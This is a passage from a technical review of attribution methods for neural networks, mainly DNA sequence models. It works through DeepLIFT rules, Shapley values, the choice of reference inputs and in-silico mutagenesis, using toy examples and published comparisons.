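where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if someone adds the features in random order. Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division with four properties: completeness, linearity, equal shares for interchangeable features, and nothing for a feature that never changes the output.

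For min(x1, x2) at (2, 1), adding x1 first changes nothing, and adding x2 then raises the output to 1. In the opposite order, adding x1 raises the output. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5, as RevealCancel does. Integrated gradients gives (0, 1) because x2 is the smaller input all along the line from the reference. An exact calculation for d features requires 2^d outputs, which is about a million for 20 features and infeasible for a 200-letter sequence, so a fast approximation would be valuable.

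Lundberg and Lee first linked DeepLIFT to Shapley values in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which described its scores as the Shapley values of a linearised version of the network. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes the approximation more precisely. At each nonlinear unit, Rescale treats all the incoming contributions as one group, computes the group's Shapley value, and divides it among them proportionally. RevealCancel does the same with two groups, one for positive contributions and one for negative. Using more groups would bring the scores closer to the exact Shapley values, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

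The grouping leaves an error even in a single ReLU. For BOTH at (2, 1), the output is 2. Both contributions are positive, so Rescale and RevealCancel divide the 2 in proportion to the inputs, giving (1.33, 0.67). But x1 alone would raise the output to 1, and x2 alone would leave it at 0, so the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5). Passing the shares through many layers adds more error. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes DeepLIFT as a biased estimator for these reasons. Another method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, had lower bias in an empirical comparison. However, it needs at least as many model evaluations as there are features, and up to the square of that number, while DeepLIFT needs a small, constant number.

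Many people now use a version of DeepLIFT called DeepSHAP. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as a way to compute Shapley values for small components of a network and pass them backwards as DeepLIFT multipliers. In practice, a program runs DeepLIFT against many references and averages the scores. The averaged scores add up to the difference between the output and the average reference output. Sarpong and Commey state that DeepSHAP is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference. The minimum example contradicts this. It uses only such layers, but Rescale gives (0, 1) where the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

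### Equal functions with unequal scores

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to DeepLIFT. They propose that an attribution method should give the same scores to any two networks that give the same output for every input, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients have this property because the chain rule gives the same result however a programmer divides a function into steps, but the ratios of finite differences that DeepLIFT uses don't obey it in general.

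Two small networks show the consequence:

- LATE: y = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- EARLY: y = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

LATE subtracts the 1 in its second layer, and EARLY subtracts it in its first. Both output 0 if x1 is at most 1, and ReLU(x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2)) if x1 is larger. They therefore compute the same function, and at (3, 1) both output 1.

In LATE, the first-layer ReLUs pass 3 and 1 through unchanged. The last ReLU's input rises from −1 on the reference to 1, and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. Rescale gives x1 a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and x2 a score of −0.5. In EARLY, the x1 ReLU's input rises from −1 on the reference to 2, and its output rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The last ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Rescale gives x1 a score of 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x2 a score of −1.

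| Method | EITHER at (1, 1) | BOTH at (1, 1) | min at (2, 1) | LATE at (3, 1) | EARLY at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
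| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

RevealCancel happens to give LATE and EARLY the same scores, but it isn't invariant either. For example, a network can compute BOTH by first computing u = 2x1 + x2 and then outputting ReLU(u − x1 − 1). The function is the same, but x1 now enters the ReLU's input through both a positive and a negative term, and the RevealCancel scores at (2, 1) change from (1.33, 0.67) to (1.4, 0.6). This kind of rearrangement doesn't change Rescale's scores, because it only affects weighted sums.

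How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the scores. If they want to know how the prediction depends on the letters of a sequence, LATE and EARLY must have the same answer, and a method that gives two answers is partly describing how the networks are built. Sundararajan and colleagues worry for this reason that scores may reflect unimportant aspects of a model. But the example doesn't show how large the effect is in trained networks. Invariance also isn't enough to make a score informative, since gradient-times-input is invariant and still gives two zeros for EITHER. More than one method is invariant, so this property can't settle which to use. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that integrated gradients was the only method with certain desirable properties, but later researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution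 Method* (2023) establishes uniqueness under four different sets of assumptions, so a user still has to decide which assumptions to accept.

### The original experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT in 2017 on images of handwritten digits and on the simulated DNA sequences with GATA1 and TAL1 motifs. The digit network was 99.2% accurate. The researchers tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels or 20% of the image, and measured how far the network's log-odds had moved towards the target. They repeated this for 1,000 images of the original digit.

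DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the predictions further than the other methods that use a backward pass. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse, so at least part of the advantage came from separating positive and negative contributions. Integrated gradients did only about as well as gradient-times-input, and using 10 points on the line instead of 5 made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and threshold problems are uncommon on this data set. The results on these images therefore gave little support to the main argument for using a reference. Erasing a pixel also meant setting it to zero, which was its value in DeepLIFT's reference.

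The DNA test was closer to the intended use. The network had two layers of filters, a layer that averaged their outputs over the sequence, and a final layer that combined the averages. All the methods used the background letter frequencies as the reference, so gradient-times-input became the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the reference. In each test sequence, the researchers found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each match. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores for the task of detecting TAL1 and low scores for the task of detecting GATA1. For the task of detecting both, it should give both motifs high scores, and higher ones when both are present. Scores should also rise with the strength of the match.

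Gradient-times-input did poorly on that last point. Its scores jumped when the match reached a log-odds of about 7 and barely varied among stronger matches, so some weak matches got very high scores. This is the same threshold problem that a filter with a negative bias has, but in a trained network. Scores from integrated gradients and both DeepLIFT rules rose more gradually.

When the task was to detect whether a sequence contained both motifs, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale all occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less in sequences that contained both. The minimum example gives reason to expect such misses. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel had none, but using RevealCancel in every layer made the maps noisier, probably because it assigned importance to filters that had not activated. Using Rescale in the filter layers and RevealCancel in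 the final layer produced the cleanest maps.

That mixture is a sensible response to a known weakness, but it was chosen after seeing the results of one small network on artificial sequences. RevealCancel throughout had worked best on the digit network. Together, the two experiments show that the choice of rule matters, but not which rule suits a new model.

### Pooling, attention and normalisation in current software

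DeepLIFT needs a rule for each operation in a network, and the 2017 paper had none for several that are now common. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, compared the available programs. The original *deeplift* package and their own *innsight* offered both Rescale and RevealCancel. Captum, a widely used library from Meta, had only Rescale, and this was still true of its source code in June 2026. Many users therefore can't run RevealCancel, the rule that did best in the original experiments. Captum and similar programs alter the ordinary backward pass one operation at a time, whereas RevealCancel requires the contributions that entered the unit from the previous layer.

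How DeepLIFT should handle max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, was still an open question in 2017. The 2016 version assigned the whole change in the maximum to the value that is largest on the input. Suppose two values are 1 and 5 on the reference and 1 and 0 on the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 1, and the 2016 rule assigns this fall to the first value. But that value hasn't changed, so it can't be responsible, and calculating its multiplier would require dividing by zero. Captum's current rule assigns a rise in the maximum to the value that is largest on the input, and a fall to the value that is largest on the reference, so the second value gets the whole −4 in this example.

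The rule satisfies completeness but gives the second-largest value no credit. If two filter outputs rise from 0 to 5 and 4.9, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0, while their Shapley values are 2.55 and 2.45. In a DNA model, a second motif that matches almost as well could disappear from the map. *innsight* can treat max-pooling as averaging during the backward pass, which spreads the credit but generally breaks completeness. Koenen and Wright also found that the *shap* package gave different DeepSHAP scores from Captum and *innsight*, mainly because it handled max-pooling differently. Captum's later code, like *shap*, compares the maximum on the input with the maximum on the reference and works from the larger.

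An attention layer gives each position a weighted average of values from other positions, with weights computed from the same input, so it multiplies two quantities that both differ from the reference. Captum multiplies the change in each quantity by the average of the other quantity's two values, a rule Shrikumar and colleagues derived for products in 2016. If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 2.2, from 0.2 to 2.4. The weight gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 of this change and the value gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. With ordinary slopes, the shares would be 1.8 and 1.6, which add up to 3.4. For the softmax that produces the weights, Captum breaks the calculation into exponentials, a sum and a division, and applies a rule to each.

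Normalisation layers rescale a network's activities to keep them in a steady range. Batch normalisation uses fixed averages once training is over, so it is a linear step and needs no special rule. But *innsight* applies RevealCancel only when the nonlinear function directly follows the weighted sum. If batch normalisation comes between them, it uses Rescale, even if the user has asked for RevealCancel. Layer normalisation is nonlinear because it divides by a spread that depends on the current input. Captum has rules for squaring, for multiplication and for one divided by a square root, so it can handle a layer whose code spells out these steps, but its list of intercepted operations doesn't include a plain square root. Two implementations of the same normalisation may therefore get different scores, as with LATE and EARLY.

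When the software has no rule for an operation, it usually uses the ordinary slope, and the scores may then no longer add up to the difference in outputs. Comparing their sum with that difference reveals the error, but not every program does so automatically. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, part of the documentation for the genomic sequence toolkit tangermeme, gives an example using BPNet, a network that reads 2,114 letters and predicts both the total amount of protein binding and its profile over 1,000 positions. For the total, the sums were correct to about one part in ten million. For the profile, the software had no rule for a step that multiplied the network's outputs by their own softmax, and the sums were off by between 0.66 and 1.40 for a sequence with a strong GATA2 site. tangermeme printed a warning, but the version of Captum in the demonstration did not.

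The faulty maps looked plausible. At a weaker site, GATAA without its usual neighbouring letters, the motif stood out clearly until the developer registered the missing step, and then it vanished. The corrected map was the better description, because the network predicted little binding there. To make the repair, the developer chose to credit each position's change to that position's own output, although a softmax makes every position depend on all the others. The contributions matched the expected total to within rounding error, but they could do so even if the total were divided wrongly among them.

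## Choosing the reference

DeepLIFT's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference chosen by the user. Shrikumar and colleagues call this choice critical and suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a sequence with a logit of 5, the scores explain an increase of 5 if the reference is a random sequence with a logit of 0, but a decrease of 2 if the reference differs by a single letter and has a logit of 7.

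### Two references, opposite signs

GATA1 binds to both GATAA and GATTA. Suppose a model adds 2 to the logit for an A at the fourth position of the site, adds 1 for a T, and subtracts 1 for a C or a G. A biologist wants to know what the T contributed in a sequence that contains GATTA.

One sensible reference is background DNA. If it is 30% A, 20% C, 20% G and 30% T, the position adds an average of 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 to the logit. The T adds 1, so it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another sensible reference is the version of the sequence that most people carry, which in this example has GATAA. The A there adds 2, so the T scores 1 − 2 = −1.

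Both scores are correct. The T helps explain why the protein binds here at all, and it also explains why the protein binds less strongly here than to the common version. A different attribution method wouldn't help choose between the scores. The position enters the logit as a plain weighted sum, so DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give +0.5 with the first reference and −1 with the second.

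### Features that match the reference

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both multiply by the difference between the input and the reference, xi − xi′, so a feature with the same value in both scores zero, however much the network relies on it. For example, a pixel that is black (0) in both the photograph and the reference scores zero, as any black pixel does under gradient-times-input.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show how the reference affects attributions for a photograph of a killer whale. A black reference gives no credit to the black parts of the whale, and a reference of any other single colour gives none to pixels of that colour. They also imagine a medical model with blood sugar as an input. A reading of zero would be fatal, but with an all-zeros reference it would get no credit for the patient's predicted risk.

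One way to avoid matching pixels is to set every pixel of the reference as far as possible from its value in the photograph. But that reference contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information.

### References for DNA

Five kinds of reference are in use for DNA, and they differ in what they keep from the sequence.

| Reference | What it keeps | What the total leaves out | Resemblance to training data |
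|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Only the length | Nothing | None, unless the network has seen unknown letters |
| Average letter frequencies | The composition of background DNA | Effects of that average composition | Weak: each position is a blend of letters |
| Shuffled letters | The sequence's own letter counts | Effects of letter counts alone | Partial: real letters, unusual neighbours |
| Pair-preserving shuffle | Counts of letters and neighbouring pairs | Effects of those counts alone | Closer, but longer patterns are missing |
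| Real inactive sequence | Whatever the two sequences share | Effects of what they share | Good, if training included such sequences |

*Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants*, a study of DNA variants and Alzheimer's disease, used all zeros as the reference, interpreting them as a sequence of unknown letters (written as N in genome files). This is reasonable for a network whose training data included long runs of N. Any other network's output for this reference is arbitrary, which can affect the scores.

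The GATAA filter and its altered copy give the same output for every DNA sequence, but an all-zeros reference leads to different scores for the same letters. In the original filter, each letter of an exact match scores 0.2. In the copy, the ReLU's input rises from −14 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/15. The first G has a weight of 11, so it scores 0.73, while the other four letters score 0.07 each.

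Using average letter frequencies as the reference avoids this fault because the four entries at each position still sum to 1. The 10 added to the copy's weights therefore cancels, and the two filters get the same scores. But a network's training data contain nothing like a position that is 30% A and 20% C, because each position in them is a single letter.

Shuffled copies consist of whole letters and have the same letter counts as the original, so the difference in output can't come from those counts. Suppose a network counts the Gs and Cs in a sequence that has six of them. The scores add up to 6 with an all-zeros reference, but to 0 with shuffled copies, because every copy also has six.

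The individual scores are not zero, however. Averaged over many shuffles, each G or C scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and each A or T scores −0.6, so the map shows a pattern even though the order of the letters has no effect on the output. *UniChrom*, a 2026 paper on predicting contacts between distant stretches of DNA, says that shuffled references ensure that differences in predictions reflect functional patterns rather than basic sequence properties. That is true of the total, but the scores of individual letters can still reflect a basic property such as GC content.

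Users often want attributions to exclude base composition, since a data set's positive and negative examples may differ in GC content for reasons unrelated to binding. Someone who suspects that a network relies on GC content needs a different reference.

Plain shuffling also changes which letters are neighbours. In human DNA, G follows C much less often than the letter frequencies would predict, so a plain shuffle tends to contain too many CG pairs. A pair-preserving shuffle, usually called a dinucleotide shuffle, keeps the count of every neighbouring pair but still breaks up longer patterns. For example, it can turn GATAAG into GAATAG, which has the same five pairs (GA, AT, TA, AA and AG) but no GATAA. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, caution that results can depend on whether shuffling creates sequences outside the training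 distribution.

Real inactive sequences are the most natural references, but they contain motifs of their own, and a letter that matches the reference at the same position gets no credit. Real DNA can also provide a more specific comparison. *DARDN* describes a network that distinguishes constitutive binding sites for the protein CTCF from sites gained in cancer. To explain the gained sites, *DARDN* averages the letters at each position over a random 80% of the constitutive sites and uses the result as the reference. The scores then show how a gained site differs from a constitutive one. They are much less informative about what makes either a CTCF site, because letters that nearly all constitutive sites share at a position get little credit.

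### Averaging over many shuffles

A single shuffle is a poor reference because the scores depend too much on chance. A letter that makes up 30% of a sequence will be unchanged at a given position in about 30% of shuffles, and then scores zero. Shuffling can also create motifs. A random 200-letter sequence with the letter frequencies above has about a 27% chance of containing GATAA. If one GATAA is enough for a high output, the reference output may be as high as the output being explained, and the scores then add up to zero. Averaging the scores over many shuffles reduces both effects, but computation grows in proportion to the number of shuffles.

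Averaging the shuffles first gives a single reference that approaches the sequence's own letter frequencies. For a weighted sum, this reference would give the same scores as scoring against each shuffle and averaging the results. But a network's output for a blend of letters generally differs from the average of its outputs for whole letters, so its scores may differ too.

Recent work often uses 20 pair-preserving shuffles per sequence. Hu, Horlbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, used 20 with DeepLIFT to explain a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. Krumwiede, Hollaus and colleagues (2026), in *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, also used 20 shuffles to break up motifs while keeping the pair counts. Twenty is also the default in tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap* function.

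Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, used 10 references. They explained a model of gene activity in oilseed rape with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many references. They had replaced the protein-coding stretches with Ns so that the model couldn't use them to recognise related genes. They made the references by shuffling the letters in the unmasked stretches and leaving the masks in place. The masked positions are therefore identical in the input and the references and automatically score zero, which is useful here, although the same rule is a nuisance for black pixels when the reference is a black image.

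Some studies compare every sequence with the same set of references. *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* used 100 randomly chosen regulatory sequences, shuffled in a way that preserves the counts of adjacent letter pairs. These references don't have the same letter counts as the sequence under study, so the scores can include effects of its composition. Using shuffles of the sequence itself as references would remove those effects from the total of the scores.

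### Hypothetical contributions

An attribution map usually shows a score only for the letter present at each position. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe hypothetical contribution scores, which estimate what each of the absent letters would have scored in its place. The calculation keeps DeepLIFT's multipliers from the original input and changes only the letter. If m(b) is the multiplier for letter b at some position, and r(c) is the reference's entry for letter c there, the hypothetical score of b is

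h(b) = m(b) − Σc r(c) × m(c)

The sum runs over all four letters. For the T in GATTA, the multipliers are 2 for A, −1 for C, −1 for G and 1 for T. With background letter frequencies as the reference, the sum is 0.5, so the hypothetical scores are 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The score for T equals its actual score. The others show that an A would have scored higher and a C or G lower. Shrikumar and colleagues compare the result to autocomplete, because it reveals the pattern the network responds to in that region even when the sequence matches that pattern imperfectly. Their motif-finding program, TF-MoDISco, gave better results when they supplied the hypothetical scores along with the actual ones.

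With GATAA as the reference, the sum is 2 and the four scores become 0, −3, −3 and −1. Each is 1.5 lower than before, so the gaps between them are the same. For a weighted sum, changing the reference only shifts all four scores by the same amount, and a reader who sees all four can tell that T is better than C or G and worse than A. In a network with nonlinear units, the multipliers can also change with the reference, so the gaps may change.

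Another weakness of the estimate is that a new letter would change the multipliers. When a sequence exactly matches the original GATAA filter and the reference is all zeros, the hypothetical scores at the first position are 0.2 for G and 0 for the other three letters. Going by these scores, replacing the G would lower the output by 0.2, but the output would actually fall from 1 to 0.

### Measured comparisons

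Sturmfels and colleagues compared references on 1,000 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. They computed scores with each reference, removed the highest-scoring pixels, and measured how far the logit fell. Averaging over training images or random noise did better than most of the alternatives. A blurred copy of the photograph also did well, especially when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, so the ranking depended partly on the removal method. When they removed a box around the centre of each map, every reference did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. They did not conclude which reference was best.

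The evidence for DNA is more decisive, though limited. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (2021), Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje built artificial data sets from measurements of open DNA in five types of human cell. They located known motifs in real 400-letter sequences, scrambled the sequences with a pair-preserving shuffle, and put the motifs back in their original positions. They then trained two networks per cell type and checked, on 10,000 sequences per cell type, whether the highest scores fell inside motifs. DeepLIFT consistently did better with several pair-preserving shuffles as references than with all zeros or letter frequencies. More shuffles helped, but the gains tapered off after 20. The choice of reference also mattered more than whether DeepLIFT used Rescale throughout or RevealCancel in the later layers.

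The design of the test may favour shuffled references. The networks were trained on shuffled DNA with motifs inserted, so shuffled references resembled their training data, which might not be true for a network trained on real DNA. Comparing an input with its shuffle was also close to comparing the same background with and without motifs, which is almost exactly the contrast the test rewarded. The result supports using shuffled references to find motifs, but it gives little evidence about which reference suits other purposes.

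Prakash and colleagues also found that integrated gradients can use unrealistic inputs even when the reference is realistic. The method computes gradients at blends of the reference and the input, and along these blends the logit sometimes moved further from its final value before reaching it. They suspect this is why integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient-times-input.

Two smaller demonstrations show that the effect isn't limited to images or DNA. In a regression example, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) replaced an all-zeros reference with the average value of each feature, and the integrated-gradients scores of three features visibly shifted. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) sorted a model's predictions into groups with similar attributions. On an artificial data set, both the groups and the feature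 importance varied greatly with DeepLIFT's reference, and there was no natural choice of reference for that data.

### Whether any reference is neutral

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* describes the reference value as typical and uninformative, but not every problem has exactly one such value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a reference that has an output near zero and contains no signal. The first condition is easy to check, but several references can meet it. The toy function BOTH outputs 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With these as references, DeepLIFT's scores for the input (1, 1) are (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The second condition would rule out (1, 0) and (0, 1), since each contains a binding site. But in a real network, the user can't decide what counts as signal without knowing what the network responds to, which is what they were trying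 to find out.

According to Ancona and colleagues, choosing a reference is difficult because most networks can't run with a feature missing. The user has to put some value in its place, and that value could also occur as a real measurement. They call zero the canonical choice, "although arbitrary". Averaging over many references doesn't remove the problem, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, because the user must then choose a distribution, and each distribution reflects its own assumption about what a missing feature would look like.

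The best reply to this objection is that a reference doesn't have to be neutral. Shrikumar and colleagues treat the choice of reference as dependent on the problem. They regard the lack of a reference in plain gradients as a limitation, because slopes describe the output only near one input. On this view, it is legitimate to compare a cancer-gained CTCF site with constitutive ones, even though the constitutive sites aren't neutral. The objection does rule out a single number for how important a letter is, but it doesn't apply to a statement such as "the T adds 0.5 relative to background DNA", which specifies its reference.

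This reply requires papers to state the reference, and it means that letter heights can't be compared between maps that used different references. It also doesn't justify every reference. A comparison with 200 blanks is explicit, but it means little if the network was never trained on blanks.

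## In-silico mutagenesis: changing the input and predicting again

In-silico mutagenesis (ISM) compares a sequence with its close variants, so the user doesn't have to find a neutral reference. In a saturation mutagenesis experiment, biologists make every single-letter variant of a real sequence and measure the activity of each. ISM is the computer version of this experiment, with predictions in place of measurements.

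In genomics, the method goes back at least to two neural networks from 2015. Alipanahi and colleagues built DeepBind to predict which DNA and RNA sequences a protein binds. *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* follows DeepBind in drawing a "mutation map" of the effects of all single-letter substitutions. Zhou and Troyanskaya's DeepSEA predicts chromatin features, such as how accessible a stretch of DNA is to proteins, and *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* describes a similar analysis with DeepSEA. *Global importance analysis* (Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues, 2021) calls ISM the gold standard for interpreting neural networks in genomics.

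### The procedure

For a sequence of L letters, the program follows these steps:

1. Run the model on the original sequence and store the output.
2. Replace the letter at one position with each of the three other letters in turn. Run the model each time and subtract the original output from the new one.
3. Restore the original letter and repeat step 2 at every other position.

This takes 3L predictions plus one for the original, so a 200-letter sequence needs 601. The result is a grid with four rows and L columns. In each column, the entry for the letter already present is zero.

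Every other entry is the model's predicted effect of a real single-letter variant. If most people have a T at some position and one person has a C, the entry for C is the predicted effect of having C instead of T. Slopes and DeepLIFT scores generally don't measure this effect directly. People inherit two copies of most of their DNA, so *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* mutates both copies of a person's own sequence and records the change in output.

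*Accelerating in silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* (Schreiber, Nair and colleagues, 2022) points out that ISM also works on models that have no gradients, because it only needs their outputs. The number of predictions doesn't depend on how many outputs the model has. For *Basset*, one round of ISM gives a map for each of the 164 cell types, while a gradient method would generally need 164 backward passes.

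### From three changes to one score

An attribution map has one score per position, but ISM yields three changes. Researchers have combined them in several ways:

- Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019), in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, define the ISM score as the largest drop in output among the three substitutions.
- Michielsen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms*, average the predictions for all four letters at a position and subtract that average from each prediction. The score of the letter present is then how far the original output exceeds the average.
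- Koo and colleagues square the three changes, add them and take the square root.

*Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* adds up the three changes. This sum is −4 times the mean-centred score, so the two maps differ only in scale and sign.

The methods can rank the same letters differently. In the GATA1 example from the discussion of references, an A at the fourth position of the site adds 2 to the logit, a T adds 1, and a C or a G subtracts 1. The table compares a T and a C at that position with an unrelated letter whose replacement always lowers the logit by 1.5.

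| Letter present | Changes in the logit | Largest drop | Mean-centred | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T in GATTA | A +1, C −2, G −2 | 2 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| C in GATCA | A +3, G 0, T +2 | 0 | −1.25 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated letter | −1.5 for all three | 1.5 | 1.13 | 2.60 |

The T has the largest drop, because replacing it with a C or a G lowers the output most. Mean-centring ranks the unrelated letter first, because every substitution there lowers the output, whereas replacing the T with an A raises it. The root of summed squares ranks the C first, even though no substitution there lowers the output. Squaring removes the signs, so a tall letter on such a map may be one that lowers the prediction. The largest drop, by contrast, gives the C a score of 0, so the map doesn't show that GATCA is one letter away from a strong site.

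Mean-centring brings back a kind of reference, an equal mixture of the four letters. However, ISM runs the network on four real sequences and averages the outputs, instead of running it on one blended sequence.

### The cost of full ISM

The number of predictions grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and each prediction also takes longer on a longer sequence. Michielsen and colleagues studied a network that reads 6,144 letters of RNA sequence and predicts how often cells keep a segment called an exon in the finished molecule. Each exon requires 18,432 mutant predictions. They had data for 68,215 exons in the hippocampus but ran ISM on only 9,929 because of the computation required. That still took about 183 million predictions for each of five trained copies of the network.

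Two shortcuts give the same scores as full ISM with less computation. Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) observed in *fastISM* that most of the computation in ISM is redundant. Convolutional networks slide filters along the sequence, and a single mutation changes a filter's output only where the filter overlaps it. A five-letter filter has 196 possible positions on a 200-letter sequence, and at most five of them overlap the mutation. fastISM reuses the outputs from the other positions and recalculates only the affected region in each layer. It runs more than ten times as fast as ordinary ISM on common convolutional networks. For networks with many outputs, it's also much faster than methods that use a backward pass.

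Schreiber and colleagues' program, Yuzu, goes further by using compressed sensing, which recovers many values from fewer measurements when most of the values are zero. They compare it to pooled medical testing, in which a laboratory puts each person's sample into several shared pools and works out from the pool results who is positive. In a convolutional layer, the difference between the mutant's activities and the original's is zero nearly everywhere, so Yuzu mixes the differences from many mutants, runs the mixtures through the layer and separates the results. The number of passes stays constant regardless of sequence length, and the speedup is more than tenfold on several common architectures.

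Both programs depend on a mutation having only local effects inside the network. This isn't true of a network with an attention layer, which lets every position influence every other. Sasse and colleagues measured a tenfold speedup from Yuzu on a network with three convolutional layers, but only a fivefold speedup with eight. They couldn't run Yuzu on sequences longer than 2,000 letters with their graphics processor.

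### Estimating mutations from gradients

The method of Sasse and colleagues works on any network with gradients, but it is an approximation. Replacing letter b0 with b1 lowers one input from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed constant over that step, the change in output would be

∂f/∂x(b1) − ∂f/∂x(b0)

For the position with a G and slopes of 0.2, −0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T, the estimated effects are −0.7 for an A, −1.0 for a C and −0.6 for a T. One backward pass provides the slopes for the whole sequence. Sasse and colleagues timed both methods on ten sequences of each length:

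| Sequence length | Full ISM (seconds) | Gradient estimate (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 3.29 | 0.13 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 22.41 | 0.15 | 149 |
| 5,000 | 238.41 | 0.23 | 1,037 |
| 20,000 | 6,126.65 | 0.75 | 8,169 |

To test the accuracy, they used a network that predicts how open a 251-letter stretch of mouse DNA is in 81 types of immune cell. On 9,158 stretches from a chromosome left out of training, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.7 with full ISM, and 87% of the maps had a correlation of at least 0.6. Full ISM maps from two copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights, had an average correlation of only 0.58 with each other. They concluded that the approximation error lies within the networks' own uncertainty.

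That comparison shows that ISM maps vary a good deal between trainings, but it doesn't make the approximation's error any smaller for a user explaining one particular network. The error is also systematic, because it arises where the network's response is nonlinear. If the GATAA filter had a bias of −4.5, for example, an exact match would output 0.5, and replacing any of its letters would lower the output to 0. The estimate from the slopes would be a fall of 1, twice the true effect. For a sequence with one wrong letter, the ReLU would be inactive and all the slopes would be zero, so the estimated effect of correcting the letter would also be zero, when the correction would actually raise the output by 0.5.

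Agreement also changed during training in a way that fits this explanation. It reached 0.85 after seven passes through the data, then fell to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted best on new data. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the network learned simple additive effects first and interactions later. They suggest finding strong interactions by looking for sequences where the two methods disagree, but they haven't tested this.

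Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, also found that ISM was harder to approximate for more accurate networks. They trained some networks only to tell RNA that encodes proteins from RNA that doesn't, and others to predict the protein as well, which improved their classification. For the more accurate networks, even the best gradient-based estimate of ISM agreed with full ISM much less well than the worst estimate did for the classification-only networks. Averaging the estimates over many RNA molecules recovered most of the general pattern, so they were still useful for finding common motifs. Valencia and Hendrix calculated that full ISM on their 52,000 training sequences would have taken 7 to 22 times as long. For the effect of one mutation in one molecule, it's safer to run the model on the mutant.

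Full ISM is rarely practical for the largest models. The AlphaGenome models take a million letters as input, so one complete map would require three million runs of a very large network. But ISM can be limited to the positions of interest. Predicting the effect of one variant takes two predictions, and mapping a 200-letter regulatory region takes 600 mutant predictions, even within a million-letter input. Another option is to perturb whole regulatory elements instead of single letters. *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) introduces CREME, a toolkit for doing this. CREME was first applied to Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity from about 196,000 letters and would need almost 590,000 mutant predictions for a complete map.

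### Redundant and cooperating features

The main weakness of ISM is that it changes one thing at a time, and running it faster doesn't fix that. For the three toy functions, the equivalent of a mutation is to set one input to 0 and leave the other at 1. The score is the original output minus the new one.

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Output with one site removed | ISM scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
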